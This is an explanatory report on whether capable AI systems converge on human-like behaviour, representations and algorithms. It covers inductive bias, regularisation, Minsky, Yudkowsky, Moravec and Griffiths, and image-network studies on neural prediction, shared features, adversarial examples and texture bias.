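# Would superintelligent systems come to think like humans? Inductive bias, regularisation and the case for and against convergence

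## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

People and AI systems can solve the same problem in different ways, and researchers disagree about whether the difference will shrink as the systems improve. Some expect capable learners to develop much the same concepts and methods as people, because both face the same world. Others expect training to produce whichever solution is simplest for the machine, and see no reason why that should be the human one. The disagreement extends to superintelligence, meaning a system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. How such a system would think is a separate question from whether it would want what people want, though some researchers connect the two.

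Arithmetic gives a small example of the difference. A pocket calculator and a person with a pencil both get 1,692 for 47 × 36. The person multiplies 47 by 6 to get 282, multiplies 47 by 30 to get 1,410, and adds the results. This method relies on 100 memorised single-digit products, according to Exploring Binary's *Binary Multiplication*, or 55 if 2 × 9 and 9 × 2 count as the same fact.

Calculators have traditionally worked in base ten too, encoding each decimal digit in four binary digits (bits), according to *Case Study* (2015), an online tutorial on calculator arithmetic. But a decimal machine doesn't need a times table. To multiply 47 by 36 using the basic method described in a US patent, *Decimal multiplier device and method therefor*, the circuit adds 47 to a running total six times, shifts one decimal place, and adds 47 three more times. The patent also describes a faster variant,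 already in wide use at the time, in which the circuit subtracts 47 four times and then adds 470 four times, taking eight operations instead of nine.

People and calculators differ more in their errors than in their steps. People retrieve most simple products from memory, and most of their wrong answers are multiples of one of the two numbers, such as 8 × 4 = 28, according to *Neighborhood consistency in mental arithmetic*. So 6 × 7 might come out as 48. A person might also forget to carry, an example Dawson (2013) uses in *Mind Body World*. Here that would turn 282 into 242 and the final answer into 1,652. A working calculator makes neither mistake. Its errors come from running out of digits, as when many cheap models return 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3.

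What makes a multiplication difficult also differs between people and the basic circuit. Data in *Arithmetic on Your Phone* show that whatever slows people down in simple arithmetic also raises their error rate, and that they make more errors as the numbers get larger. The circuit's work depends on the sum of the multiplier's digits, so multiplying by 21 takes three additions and multiplying by 9 takes nine.

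### Three senses of "human-like"

The calculator's arithmetic is only partly human-like in *behaviour*, which covers answers and errors, because its correct answers match people's but it doesn't share their mistakes.

*Representations* are the internal patterns by which a system encodes its inputs, and they determine which inputs count as similar. A calculator that stores decimal digits represents numbers much as written human arithmetic does, unlike one that works in pure binary. In decimal, 47 and 15 have no digit in common, but in binary they are 101111 and 001111, which differ by a single bit. Dawson also mentions a machine by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that calculated in Roman numerals.

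The *algorithm* is the sequence of steps. Whether the person and the basic circuit use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. Both work through the multiplier digit by digit, but for each digit the person recalls a multiplication fact, while the circuit adds repeatedly.

These senses loosely resemble the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies those levels to AI. Marr's computational level concerns what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. His algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and his implementation level concerns the physical machinery. Behaviour doesn't fully match the computational level, because it includes errors, which an ideal solution lacks. Representations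 and algorithm both belong to Marr's middle level, but this report separates them because two systems can be alike in one and differ in the other. It leaves out the physical level because nobody in this dispute expects AI hardware to become biological.

### Why likeness in one sense does not carry over

Dawson calls two systems "weakly equivalent" if they have the same input-output behaviour. Weak equivalence reveals very little about how the systems work inside, because infinitely many algorithms can compute the same mapping. To identify the algorithm, investigators have to look at side effects such as timing, intermediate steps and systematic errors. For example, a device that takes steadily longer over 9 × 1, 9 × 2 and 9 × 3 is probably adding nines.

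A serious test of algorithmic likeness takes a lot of labour, even for one person and one puzzle. Dawson describes an example that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1972. They asked a person to think aloud while solving a puzzle in which letters stand for digits (DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT). The person talked for twenty minutes and produced 2,186 words, from which Newell and Simon drew a graph of 238 states of knowledge. They then wrote a program of 14 rules that reproduced 75 to 80 percent of the graph.

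Matching representations do not guarantee a matching algorithm either. Researchers usually compare representations by giving two systems the same inputs and checking whether the inputs that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. Systems with quite different internal circuits can get indistinguishable scores on such measures, according to *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026).

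Networks can also behave identically with different representations, or differently with the same one. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) found this in *Not all solutions are created equal* for small networks simple enough to analyse exactly. For example, a network with two linear layers turns an input x into a representation W₁x and then an output W₂W₁x. Doubling every number in W₁ and halving every number in W₂ changes the representation but not the output. More drastic changes to W₁ also preserve the output, provided W₂ undoes them. Conversely, keeping W₁ and replacing W₂ produces different outputs from the same representation. This freedom shrinks if the network must keep working when noise disturbs its weights, since it then has to use representations tailored to the task.

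*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, which seems to contradict Braun and colleagues. The conflict comes mostly from different definitions of functional similarity. The proof counts two networks as functionally similar when they preserve the same information about a task, whereas Braun and colleagues compare what the networks output. A network can hold information that doesn't affect its output.

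### How a network learns

Nobody writes a neural network's algorithm by hand. The network is a large formula full of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Most of these are weights, which set how strongly one unit's output affects the next unit. Training adjusts the parameters to fit examples. A formula with two weights is enough to show how:

price = w₁ × notebooks + w₂ × pencils

Suppose every order in the training data contains one notebook and two pencils and costs 5 euros. Training starts from arbitrary weights, say zero and zero, so the formula predicts a price of 0. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. If it is the squared error, it starts at 25. *Gradient descent* then works out how steeply the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

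w ← w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

Here η is the step size. The initial slopes are −10 for the notebook weight and −20 for the pencil weight. With η = 0.05, the weights become 0.5 and 1, the predicted price rises to 2.50 and the loss falls to 6.25. A second step gives weights of 0.75 and 1.5. Further steps bring the weights closer to 1 euro for a notebook and 2 euros for a pencil, where the loss is zero.

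Large networks learn in the same way, but with many layers and billions of parameters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that at this size it becomes hard to tell what any single parameter is for, or what procedure the whole network follows. Ku and colleagues point out that engineers know the training objective exactly, because they chose it, but nobody specified the algorithm that the network learns in order to meet it.

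### Why the data never settle the matter

A notebook at 1 euro and a pencil at 2 fit the orders perfectly, as do a notebook at 3 and a pencil at 1, or a notebook at 5 with free pencils. Any prices with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit, where w₁ is the price of a notebook and w₂ the price of a pencil. Even a million more orders of the same make-up would not distinguish between these prices, although they give different totals for a notebook alone.

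A network that takes in photographs or text faces so many possible inputs that its training data cover only a tiny fraction of them. Different solutions can therefore always agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere, so something other than the data has to determine which one the network learns. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. This is now usually called *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit its training data equally well.

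Every learner needs an inductive bias. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, no algorithm generalises well on most possible functions, so every algorithm has to favour some functions in advance. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that a learner cannot get its first bias from experience, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem that needs a starting bias.

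People have inductive biases too. A shopper who saw the stationery orders would probably guess that a notebook costs more than a pencil, and so would prefer prices of 3 and 1 to the machine's 1 and 2, although both pairs fit the data equally well.

A bias can be a hard restriction. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, which rules out many solutions. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) prefers "soft inductive biases", which leave every solution available but favour some of them. His main example is a curve with many more adjustable terms than the data require, fitted with a penalty that is steeper for higher-order terms. If the data points lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is a straight line, even though countless wigglier curves would also pass through them. Wilson also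 gives a reason to favour simple solutions. With high probability, error on new data is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the length of the solution's compressed description and shrinks as the number of examples increases.

### Regularisation

The commonest way to add a soft bias on purpose is to change what training minimises:

total = loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much fit the learner gives up for a lower penalty. *Weight decay* penalises the sum of the squared weights. *Sparsity penalties* penalise the sum of the absolute values of the weights, or of the units' activity, which pushes many of these values to exactly zero. Other methods add no penalty term. *Dropout* switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. *Early stopping* halts training when performance on held-out examples stops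 improving.

In the stationery example, weight decay favours prices of 1 and 2 over the shopper's 3 and 1, because the sum of squares is 5 for the first pair and 10 for the second. With λ = 0.1 it settles at about 0.98 and 1.96, and the lost fit is the ten cents by which these prices undercharge for the order. A sparsity penalty favours a price of 0 for notebooks and 2.50 for pencils.

Plain gradient descent arrived at 1 and 2 without a penalty. It started from zero, and each order contains twice as many pencils as notebooks, so every step moved the pencil weight twice as far. Had it started from 5 and 0, it would have stayed there. This is called *implicit* regularisation because the optimiser itself determined the solution, whereas engineers add *explicit* regularisation deliberately. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes a narrower usage, in which regularisation always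 sacrifices some fit and "inductive bias" covers the choice among solutions that fit perfectly. The wider sense of regularisation covers any pressure in training, beyond fitting the data, that favours some solutions, and it suits a question about what training selects.

Whether a solution counts as simple depends on the terms used to describe it. If we count the pencils in pairs, the same weight decay favours 2.50 for a notebook and 2.50 for a pair, although the orders have not changed. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that any predictor has a simplicity bias under some way of measuring description length. The term *simplicity bias* is therefore informative only when it means a preference for what is short or lightly penalised in the learner's own terms, which need not be human terms.

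### Four questions in one

*Convergence* is the tendency of different learners to arrive at the same behaviour, representations or algorithm. Machines could converge on one another without converging on people. For example, weight decay and plain gradient descent produce roughly the same estimate of a notebook's price, but the shopper's estimate is different. Whether capable systems will converge on people depends on four things, and the answer may differ for behaviour, representations and algorithm.

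1. Is the human solution simpler for the machine? If so, regularisation pushes towards it. In the stationery example it pushes the other way, but that example has two weights and no world behind it.
2. Is the human solution better at the task? If human concepts follow the real structure of the world, varied enough data should favour them even against a penalty, much as one order for a single notebook would settle its price. Shortcuts, cues that work in training and fail when conditions change, are what a learner can get away with until then.
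3. Does training on human data favour it? Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and the text carries traces of how the writers thought. Predicting the traces may or may not require repeating the steps.
4. Does any of this still hold above human level? Some human methods are adaptations to a small working memory, which a machine need not share. And beyond the best human performance, there is no human solution in the data to copy.

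The answer matters because people largely rely on the assumption that others think like them when they predict one another's mistakes, follow one another's reasoning and correct one another. If that assumption is wrong for a powerful AI system, its users may trust it on problems where it is unreliable, misread what its internal activity encodes, and teach it something they didn't intend when they correct it.

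## Early arguments about possible minds, from the 1980s to 2008

In the 1980s nobody could train a capable network and inspect its concepts, so researchers who wondered how other minds might work had to argue from general principles. Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He called his arguments "very weak" but said that, for brevity, he would write as though they were not.

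### Minsky's two premises

Minsky's first premise is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. He thought a mind needed certain concepts to manage these resources. The concept of a thing helps manage space and what fills it, and the concept of a goal helps manage time. He expected intelligent aliens to break hard problems into subgoals, describe objects by their parts, look for causes, remember similar problems, ration scarce resources, plan before filling in details, and have some awareness of themselves.

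An imaginary critic in Minsky's essay asks why aliens couldn't perceive whole scenes at once instead of dividing them into objects. Minsky replies that a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) subsets of features, and that no scene ever recurs in every detail. Experience would therefore be useless to a creature that stored scenes whole. Dividing scenes into objects lets a creature recognise the parts that do recur.

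That is a reason to expect similar representations, at least to the extent that both contain objects. Minsky's argument about subgoals and plans extends the claim to algorithms, though he was less sure of it. He saw no way to prove that every intelligent problem-solver must replace hard problems with easier ones, but he expected it because the method was simple and powerful and nobody had found a comparable alternative.

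His second premise, which he called sparseness, is that very simple processes are so few that different searches keep finding the same ones. He had tested this on Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow started listing every possible table, beginning with the smallest, and looked at what each machine did. Of the first few thousand machines, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer.

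Minsky concluded that a machine that counts in a similar but not identical way to ours must be far more complicated, so any search that starts with simple processes will find ordinary counting first. He thought evolution was such a search, on Earth or anywhere else.

He found arithmetic just as rigid when he tried to alter it by hand. If we remove the number 4, then 2 + 2 has to equal something else, say 5, which makes 5 an even number, and 7 and 9 as well. Once we have repaired everything, the numbers have new names but their old properties. As a schoolboy he had spent days trying to invent a third sign alongside plus and minus, and every attempt failed. His explanation is that short sets of rules are scarce, so when we slightly change a system's consequences, usually no short set of rules produces the changed version.

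Minsky also used sparseness to answer an old puzzle about meaning. Two people might agree on which things are green and yet mean quite different things by the word. He thought this unlikely, because one meaning would probably be vastly more complicated than the other, and both people would have built the simpler one first. He inferred matching representations from matching behaviour, which only works if both learners find the same things simple. Two people probably do, because their brains are similar, but a person and a network might not, just as counting pencils in pairs changed which prices weight decay favoured.

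### How far the Turing machines reach

A few thousand machines is only a fraction of those possible with two symbols and two internal states. For machines with two symbols and n internal states, plus the option of halting, there are (4(n + 1))²ⁿ possible tables. That comes to 64 tables for one state, 20,736 for two and about 16.8 million for three. Minsky said he "didn't get very far", because the number of machines grows exponentially with the number of rules.

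Listing more small Turing machines would not settle what minds are like either, because even a small machine can be universal, meaning that it can compute whatever any other Turing machine can. The blog post *Small Universal Turing Machines* explains this, and Minsky published a universal machine with only seven states in 1962. What such a machine does depends on the program on its tape, which can be arbitrarily long and strange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarks in *Complexity and Intelligence* that "small machines can unfold into whole universes". So even if a short set of rules eventually produces a mind, that mind may not be simple, and a search through simple things may not find it early.

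Minsky's claim about arithmetic is also a little too strong. If 139 and 145 were the same number, he points out, 6 would equal zero and 4 + 5 would equal 3. He dismisses such systems as useless for keeping track of real things. But clocks work like this, with 12 in place of 6, and clock arithmetic is not complicated. People count sheep with ordinary arithmetic mainly because clock arithmetic can't distinguish twelve sheep from none, not because ordinary arithmetic is simpler.

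Minsky expected sparseness to hold for a few ideas besides counting, such as utility and simple programs, and perhaps for objects and goals. But he wrote that "at some point sparseness has to fail", because complicated things come in all kinds of variations. He also warned that introspection is a poor guide to what is simple. Standing on two feet feels easy to people only because complex machinery does it for them, and some aliens might find the ability astonishing.

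Minsky also wrote that his arguments might hold only for the early stages of mental evolution, when beings still worry about survival and control of their surroundings. Communication with aliens far beyond that stage might be impossible, except perhaps about how they keep account of space and time. A superintelligence would also be beyond that stage, so his essay gives little support to the view that one would think like a person in general.

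### The space of possible minds

A year before Minsky's essay, the philosopher Aaron Sloman published *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. The phrase caught on, and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan uses it in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) to cover animals that exist, animals that could have evolved but didn't, extraterrestrials, and every AI that people might build. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats all minds as software and argues that the space is infinite.

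Sloman was more interested in the structure of the space than its size. In the 1990s he distinguished a space of designs from a space of "niches", or sets of requirements that a design might have to meet. He didn't expect any niche to have a single right design. Many different architectures succeed in biology, each with its own trade-offs, and a small change in a design can greatly change what it can do. Minsky's shared limits would count as part of a niche in this scheme. If Sloman is right, two minds could face the same requirements and meet them differently.

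Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "The Design Space of Minds-in-General" used the idea to warn against treating AIs as one kind of mind. He drew a map on which all humans fit inside one tiny dot, because a species that reproduces sexually can't vary too much. The dot is surrounded by a region of enhanced humans, then a region of whatever enhanced humans might grow into, and then everything else, including most possible AIs. He wrote that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. On this view, knowing that a mind is an AI tells us very little about it.

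The argument behind the map rests on the number of possible minds. A trillion bits can specify up to 2 to the power of a trillion minds, so a claim that *all* of them do something has that many chances to be false, while a claim that *some* mind does it has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky thought that people usually arrive at claims about all minds by imagining themselves in the mind's place.

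This argument works well against the claim that a mind must be human-like to be a mind at all. We can infer much less from it about the AI systems people will actually build, because nobody picks a design at random from the space of possible minds. Most searches can end up in the same region even if it is a tiny part of that space.

Minsky and Yudkowsky can both be right, because they in effect weight the same space of designs differently. Yudkowsky's count treats every design alike, while Minsky was in effect talking about a space weighted towards simple things, which searches reach first. Suppose every design is a string of bits. If all strings of up to a trillion bits count equally, about half of them have the full trillion, and nearly all are long and patternless. If each string of L bits instead has a weight of 4⁻ᴸ, the 2ᴸ strings of that length together weigh 2⁻ᴸ, and the strings of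 ten bits or fewer carry 99.9 percent of the total weight.

Among possible minds, training favours designs that fit the data, that engineers thought of trying, and that the optimiser can reach from its starting point. Researchers began only later to test by experiment which of those designs a network tends to learn. Some readers of the essay saw early that possible designs are not all equally likely to be built. In a comment on MinibearRex (2012), *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, a repost for discussion, stcredzero asked about the AIs that human civilisation could practically invent in the near term, as opposed to the practically boundless set of possible ones.

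The weighting needn't favour humans, because a search can concentrate on a small region that contains no human minds. Yudkowsky's essay also mentions that freely rotating wheels have evolved on three known occasions, which is slight evidence for convergence but doesn't tell us much about minds. He advised asking what a particular mind does as a result of how it is built, which is good advice for both sides of the dispute.

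### Moravec's paradox

Robots did provide some evidence about real machines in the 1980s. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he wrote that by the early 1970s, programs that did pure reasoning performed about as well as first-year college students. But when researchers attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon University had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, provided someone typed in the moves, but robotics could offer only a complex and unreliable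 machine for moving ordinary chess pieces.

Moravec roughly estimated that an average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years computing 707 digits of pi by hand, which he published in 1873, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months. In perception and movement, Moravec put the average computer at a million times *less* capable than a person. He based this on comparing the retina's circuitry with computer-vision programs, which suggested that matching one retina would take a billion computations per second, the full power of a leading supercomputer. Matching a whole brain would take ten thousand such supercomputers. These estimates are crude, but the two ratios differ by a factor of a trillion, so even large errors would not change the conclusion.

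He attributes this to evolution. Human ancestors survived for hundreds of millions of years by seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not especially good at it. They didn't notice this until computers arrived because they had nothing to compare themselves with. Chess seems harder than perception because far fewer people do it well.

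If people and machines used the same algorithms, they should find roughly the same problems hard, but the programs Moravec described did not. The paradox is also evidence against a broad reading of Minsky's sparseness. Moravec calls conscious reasoning, the part of the mind that looks most like a short list of rules, "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and says it depends on much older machinery. One would expect that machinery to have the many variations that Minsky thought would defeat sparseness.

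But Moravec was describing programs that people wrote by hand. His explanation implies that old skills are hard to reverse-engineer because they are intricate and unconscious, and a network can learn to see from examples without anyone reverse-engineering vision. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox predicts anything, and regards it as a statement about which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Tests comparing recent systems with people have since shown a more complicated pattern of easy and hard tasks.

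Moravec didn't expect the gap to last either. He thought robotics would repeat the evolution of animal minds, producing machines as competent as reptiles, then small mammals, then monkeys, and finally robots that could reason by about 2040. He expected these reasoning robots to resemble people in some ways and in others to be "like nothing the world has seen before".

### Limits that machines do not share

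Moravec's figures suggest a weakness in Minsky's first premise. Every mind has limits, but brains and computers have different ones. The cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths gives the fullest version of this objection in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), where he argues that much of what seems distinctive about human thinking is a response to three constraints: a short life, a single brain, and no way to copy its contents into another one.

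People have to learn from little data. A lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience, and anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not survive long enough to learn. People therefore need strong inductive biases that point them towards the right answer. Machine learning systems can use more data instead, which Griffiths notes is often easier and more successful than designing a good bias. The language model GPT-3, for example, trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone speaking without a break at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to say that many words. Machines therefore have less need to acquire human inductive biases.

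Griffiths contradicts Minsky most directly on subgoals, which come first on Minsky's list of what intelligent aliens would need. Griffiths holds that subgoals are a consequence of the limited computation available to a single brain, and that a system with enough computing power can plan all the way to the final goal. He thinks this is why Go experts found some moves by new AI systems alien. The systems chose those moves for a small expected advantage many steps later, and no recognisable subgoal explained them.

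His other example is the Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences to work through intermediate stages, such as completing one side. Computer analysis has shown that no position needs more than 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn. Griffiths describes them as entries in a gigantic lookup table, whereas the human method fits in a booklet.

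He borrows a formula from AI research to describe the trade-off. A reasoner should choose the computation c that maximises

(expected value of the action that c recommends) − cost(c)

This has much the same form as the formula for regularisation, with a deduction for thinking in place of the penalty. Invented numbers show what happens as the deduction shrinks. Suppose working through subgoals takes 1 unit of computation and leads to an action worth 0.90, while a full search takes 100 units and finds one worth 1.00. If the deduction is 0.01 per unit, subgoals score 0.89 and the full search scores 0. If it is 0.0001 per unit, subgoals score about 0.90 and the full search scores 0.99, so the full search becomes the better way to solve the same problem.

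Griffiths traces language, teaching and much of human culture to the third constraint. People can't transfer what they know directly, so they have to describe it, and each generation has to learn it again. An AI system can pass on what it has learned by copying it, or pool experience that many copies gathered in parallel. He expects that such systems can do without these parts of human intelligence.

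He claims that machines should think like people to the extent that they face the same constraints, and he lists cases where they face some of them. Some sciences have little data. A self-driving car has to decide quickly. A distant space probe has limited power and a slow connection to Earth, so it might end up thinking somewhat like a person. Most machines, in his view, don't face all three constraints at once.

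Milena Rmus, Mathew Hardy and Mayank Agrawal draw a stronger conclusion in Roundtable's *AI Capability isn't Humanness*, an essay written when GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were current models. All three have doctorates in cognitive science, and they cite Griffiths among the theorists they build on. They compare people and language models on computation, data, time pressure and algorithm, and predict that AI systems will become less human-like as they grow. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, but slow signals and a limited energy supply restrict how much of it a person can use at once. People also discard almost everything their senses take in. The three write that language models process their whole context in parallel and have far more time to answer than someone in danger.

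The essay's evidence is weaker than its prediction. It cites two studies in which newer or larger models did not necessarily agree more with people, but this does not show that models are becoming less human-like. Agreement also measures behaviour, while the essay is mainly about algorithms, and it acknowledges that outputs could grow more similar while the mechanisms stay different. Its contrast between parallel machines and step-by-step humans is too simple, because language models produce text one token at a time and reasoning models write out intermediate steps.

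The authors also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They work at Roundtable, which sells Proof of Human, a service that checks whether an internet user is a person, and the essay ends by inviting readers to get in touch about it. A lasting difference between people and AI would be good for that business. This is a reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

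### Machines have budgets too

Defenders of Minsky's first premise can reply that machines have limits too. Rmus, Hardy and Agrawal write that language models can scale up "as much as we want", but they concede that hardware, energy and training budgets restrict the models in practice. The history of the field fits the concession better. In a paper submitted in 1997, Moravec observed that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware, as one would expect if machines had been short of computation all along.

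More computation also helps less than it seems to. Suppose each step of a plan offers ten options. Examining every 12-step plan means looking at a trillion possibilities. A machine with a million times a person's computing power can look only six steps further ahead than the person. But if someone finds two good subgoals, the 12-step problem splits into three stretches of four steps, with 10,000 possibilities each, or 30,000 altogether. Subgoals save so much work that even a very powerful machine would benefit from them on hard enough problems. Griffiths is right that a machine with enough computation can do without subgoals, but for many problems that may be more computation than any machine will have.

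His own example, the Rubik's cube, shows how quickly the requirement grows. Even this simple puzzle has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, so a complete lookup table with one byte for each would fill 43 million terabytes.

A machine built for one task can use a solution that works only for that task. Griffiths notes that people can do many different tasks partly because they reuse what they learned on one task for another, and he expects the same kind of reuse to help in building general AI. A superintelligence would by definition be general, so it would have some additional reason to keep reusable parts, which is close to what Minsky meant by representing the world as things.

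None of this determines *which* subgoals or parts a machine would use, since that depends on which operations are easy for it. People memorise the times table because recalling a product takes them less effort than repeated addition, whereas the basic calculator circuit adds because addition uses almost none of its resources. Both economise, as Minsky said any mind must, but they use different algorithms because different operations are easy for them. A machine with a vast and reliable memory might divide a problem at points that no person would choose, since a person has to hold each intermediate result in mind while working on the next.

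## Image-recognition networks since 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional network, AlexNet, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. AlexNet was far more accurate than earlier systems, and most accounts of the current wave of AI research start with it. Researchers now had a capable learner whose internal activity they could record, which Minsky had lacked.

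ImageNet's labels come from people, but the labels don't specify which cues to use. A network could learn to associate the label "tabby cat" with the ears, the fur or the sofa in the background. If the cues people use are the best or simplest ones available, a network should end up relying on them anyway.

### Better recognition, better prediction of neurons

The first results favoured convergence. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) reports recordings from 168 neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques. IT is the last in a chain of brain areas that support object recognition, which monkeys, like people, do easily. The animals viewed 5,760 images of objects such as boats, faces and chairs, in many positions and sizes. Yamins and colleagues then ran the same images through thousands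 of candidate networks and measured how well each one sorted the objects and how well it predicted the neurons' responses.

The researchers predicted each neuron's responses from a weighted sum of the network's output units, fitting the weights on some of the images and testing the predictions on the rest. The correlation between recognition accuracy and neural prediction was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks whose designs the researchers had optimised for recognition, although the optimisation used no brain data. The best of the optimised networks predicted the neurons as well as networks chosen specifically for that task.

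They then built a larger network that matched human accuracy on the test images. Its top layer predicted 48.5 percent of the variance in IT responses, excluding the neurons' own random variation, which was nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it best matched V4, the brain area that provides most of IT's input, so the network's stages were in the same order as the brain's.

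Yamins and colleagues found that their network predicted IT neurons' responses significantly better than a hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of every label did. They made this comparison because IT neurons partly respond to categories, so any system that sorts objects correctly might have predicted them equally well.

Their result has two limits. All the candidates were layered convolutional networks, a design that resembles visual cortex, so they shared some inductive bias with the brain from the start. And even if a weighted sum shows that a network contains the information a neuron carries, the network may also rely on cues the monkey doesn't use.

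### What separately trained networks share

A year later, in *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet, each trained from different random starting weights. All four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65 and 58.84 percent. For each unit in one network, the researchers looked for the unit in another whose activity correlated with it most closely.

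Some units had a match with a correlation close to 1, while the best match for others reached only about 0.3. The networks were most similar in their first layer and least similar in their fourth. Comparing single units is a strict test, since one network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five, which leaves one unit without a match. Li and colleagues found that groups of units often covered the same features even when the individual units didn't match.

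These four networks converged only partially, even though sharing a design and training images gave them nearly ideal conditions for convergence. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison between different families of much larger models, for both images and text. They counted pairs of units that are each other's closest match and found that the count grows roughly as the number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls to about 40 percent of its previous value.

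Dravid and colleagues attribute this to features competing for a limited number of units. The most useful features each get their own unit in every network, while the growing number of less useful ones are mixed together differently in each network. Larger networks therefore have more in common in absolute terms, but each also has more that is unique to it. Neither study compared the networks with people.

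### Cues that people cannot see

By 2014 researchers had found that tiny changes to a photograph, too small for people to notice, could make a network give a confident wrong answer. They called the altered pictures *adversarial examples*. The usual way to make one is gradient descent applied to the picture. The attacker leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts the pixels of an image x until the loss for some wrong label t is as low as possible:

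minimise loss(x′, t), keeping x′ within a small distance ε of x

Many researchers regarded adversarial examples as glitches. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the changes manipulate cues that really do predict the label. They define a feature f as any number computed from the image. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if

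average of y · f(x) > 0

and *robustly useful* if this average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a measure of ear shape averages 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by only 0.1. The average stays at 0.7 or above, so the feature is robust. Another feature, which adds up a faint pattern across thousands of pixels, averages 0.5. Tiny changes to every pixel also add up, so an attacker can lower it by 1, to −0.5. A person would never use the second feature, but ordinary training does not penalise its use, because using it lowers the loss.

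To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took each training photograph, picked a category at random and altered the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to that category. They then gave the picture the new label. To a person, the new labels look wrong, with dogs labelled as ships and ships as frogs. When they trained a new network on these pictures, it achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It could have learned this only from the invisible changes, so those changes must carry information that also holds for ordinary photographs.

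In another version they relabelled the images by a fixed rule, for example labelling every cat "deer". The visible shape of a cat then predicted the label "deer" perfectly in training, and a network that relied on it would call every normal cat a deer. The networks still did better than chance on normal photographs, so they had learned the invisible cue even though a visible one was available. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues reproduced both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026).

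This is strong evidence against the idea that human labels lead a learner to use the cues humans use. An adversarial example made for one network often fools others trained separately, and Ilyas and colleagues think this happens because the networks learn similar features that people can't see. If so, the networks have converged with one another, but on features people don't use.

Crawford and colleagues show that this explanation covers only some adversarial examples. They trained four more copies of each attacked network from different starting weights and checked whether the altered images also changed the copies' answers. Very small alterations often affected only the attacked network, while larger ones usually affected the copies too. In another test, they randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images. Images from a standard attack kept their false label 95 percent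 of the time, but images designed to fool a single network went back to their true label 86 percent of the time. Crawford and colleagues call the second kind "bugs" because these images exploit blind spots in one network rather than a general pattern in the data.

Some invisible cues may also be less alien than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are small patterns entangled with features that people recognise, which may make them easier to interpret. Others are artefacts of the dataset with no connection to anything people use.

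### Texture, shape and shortcuts

Networks can also favour cues that people see but don't rely on. Robert Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They used style transfer, an image-editing method, to give one object the surface of another, for example a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories, and the researchers counted how often their answers matched the shape and how often the texture.

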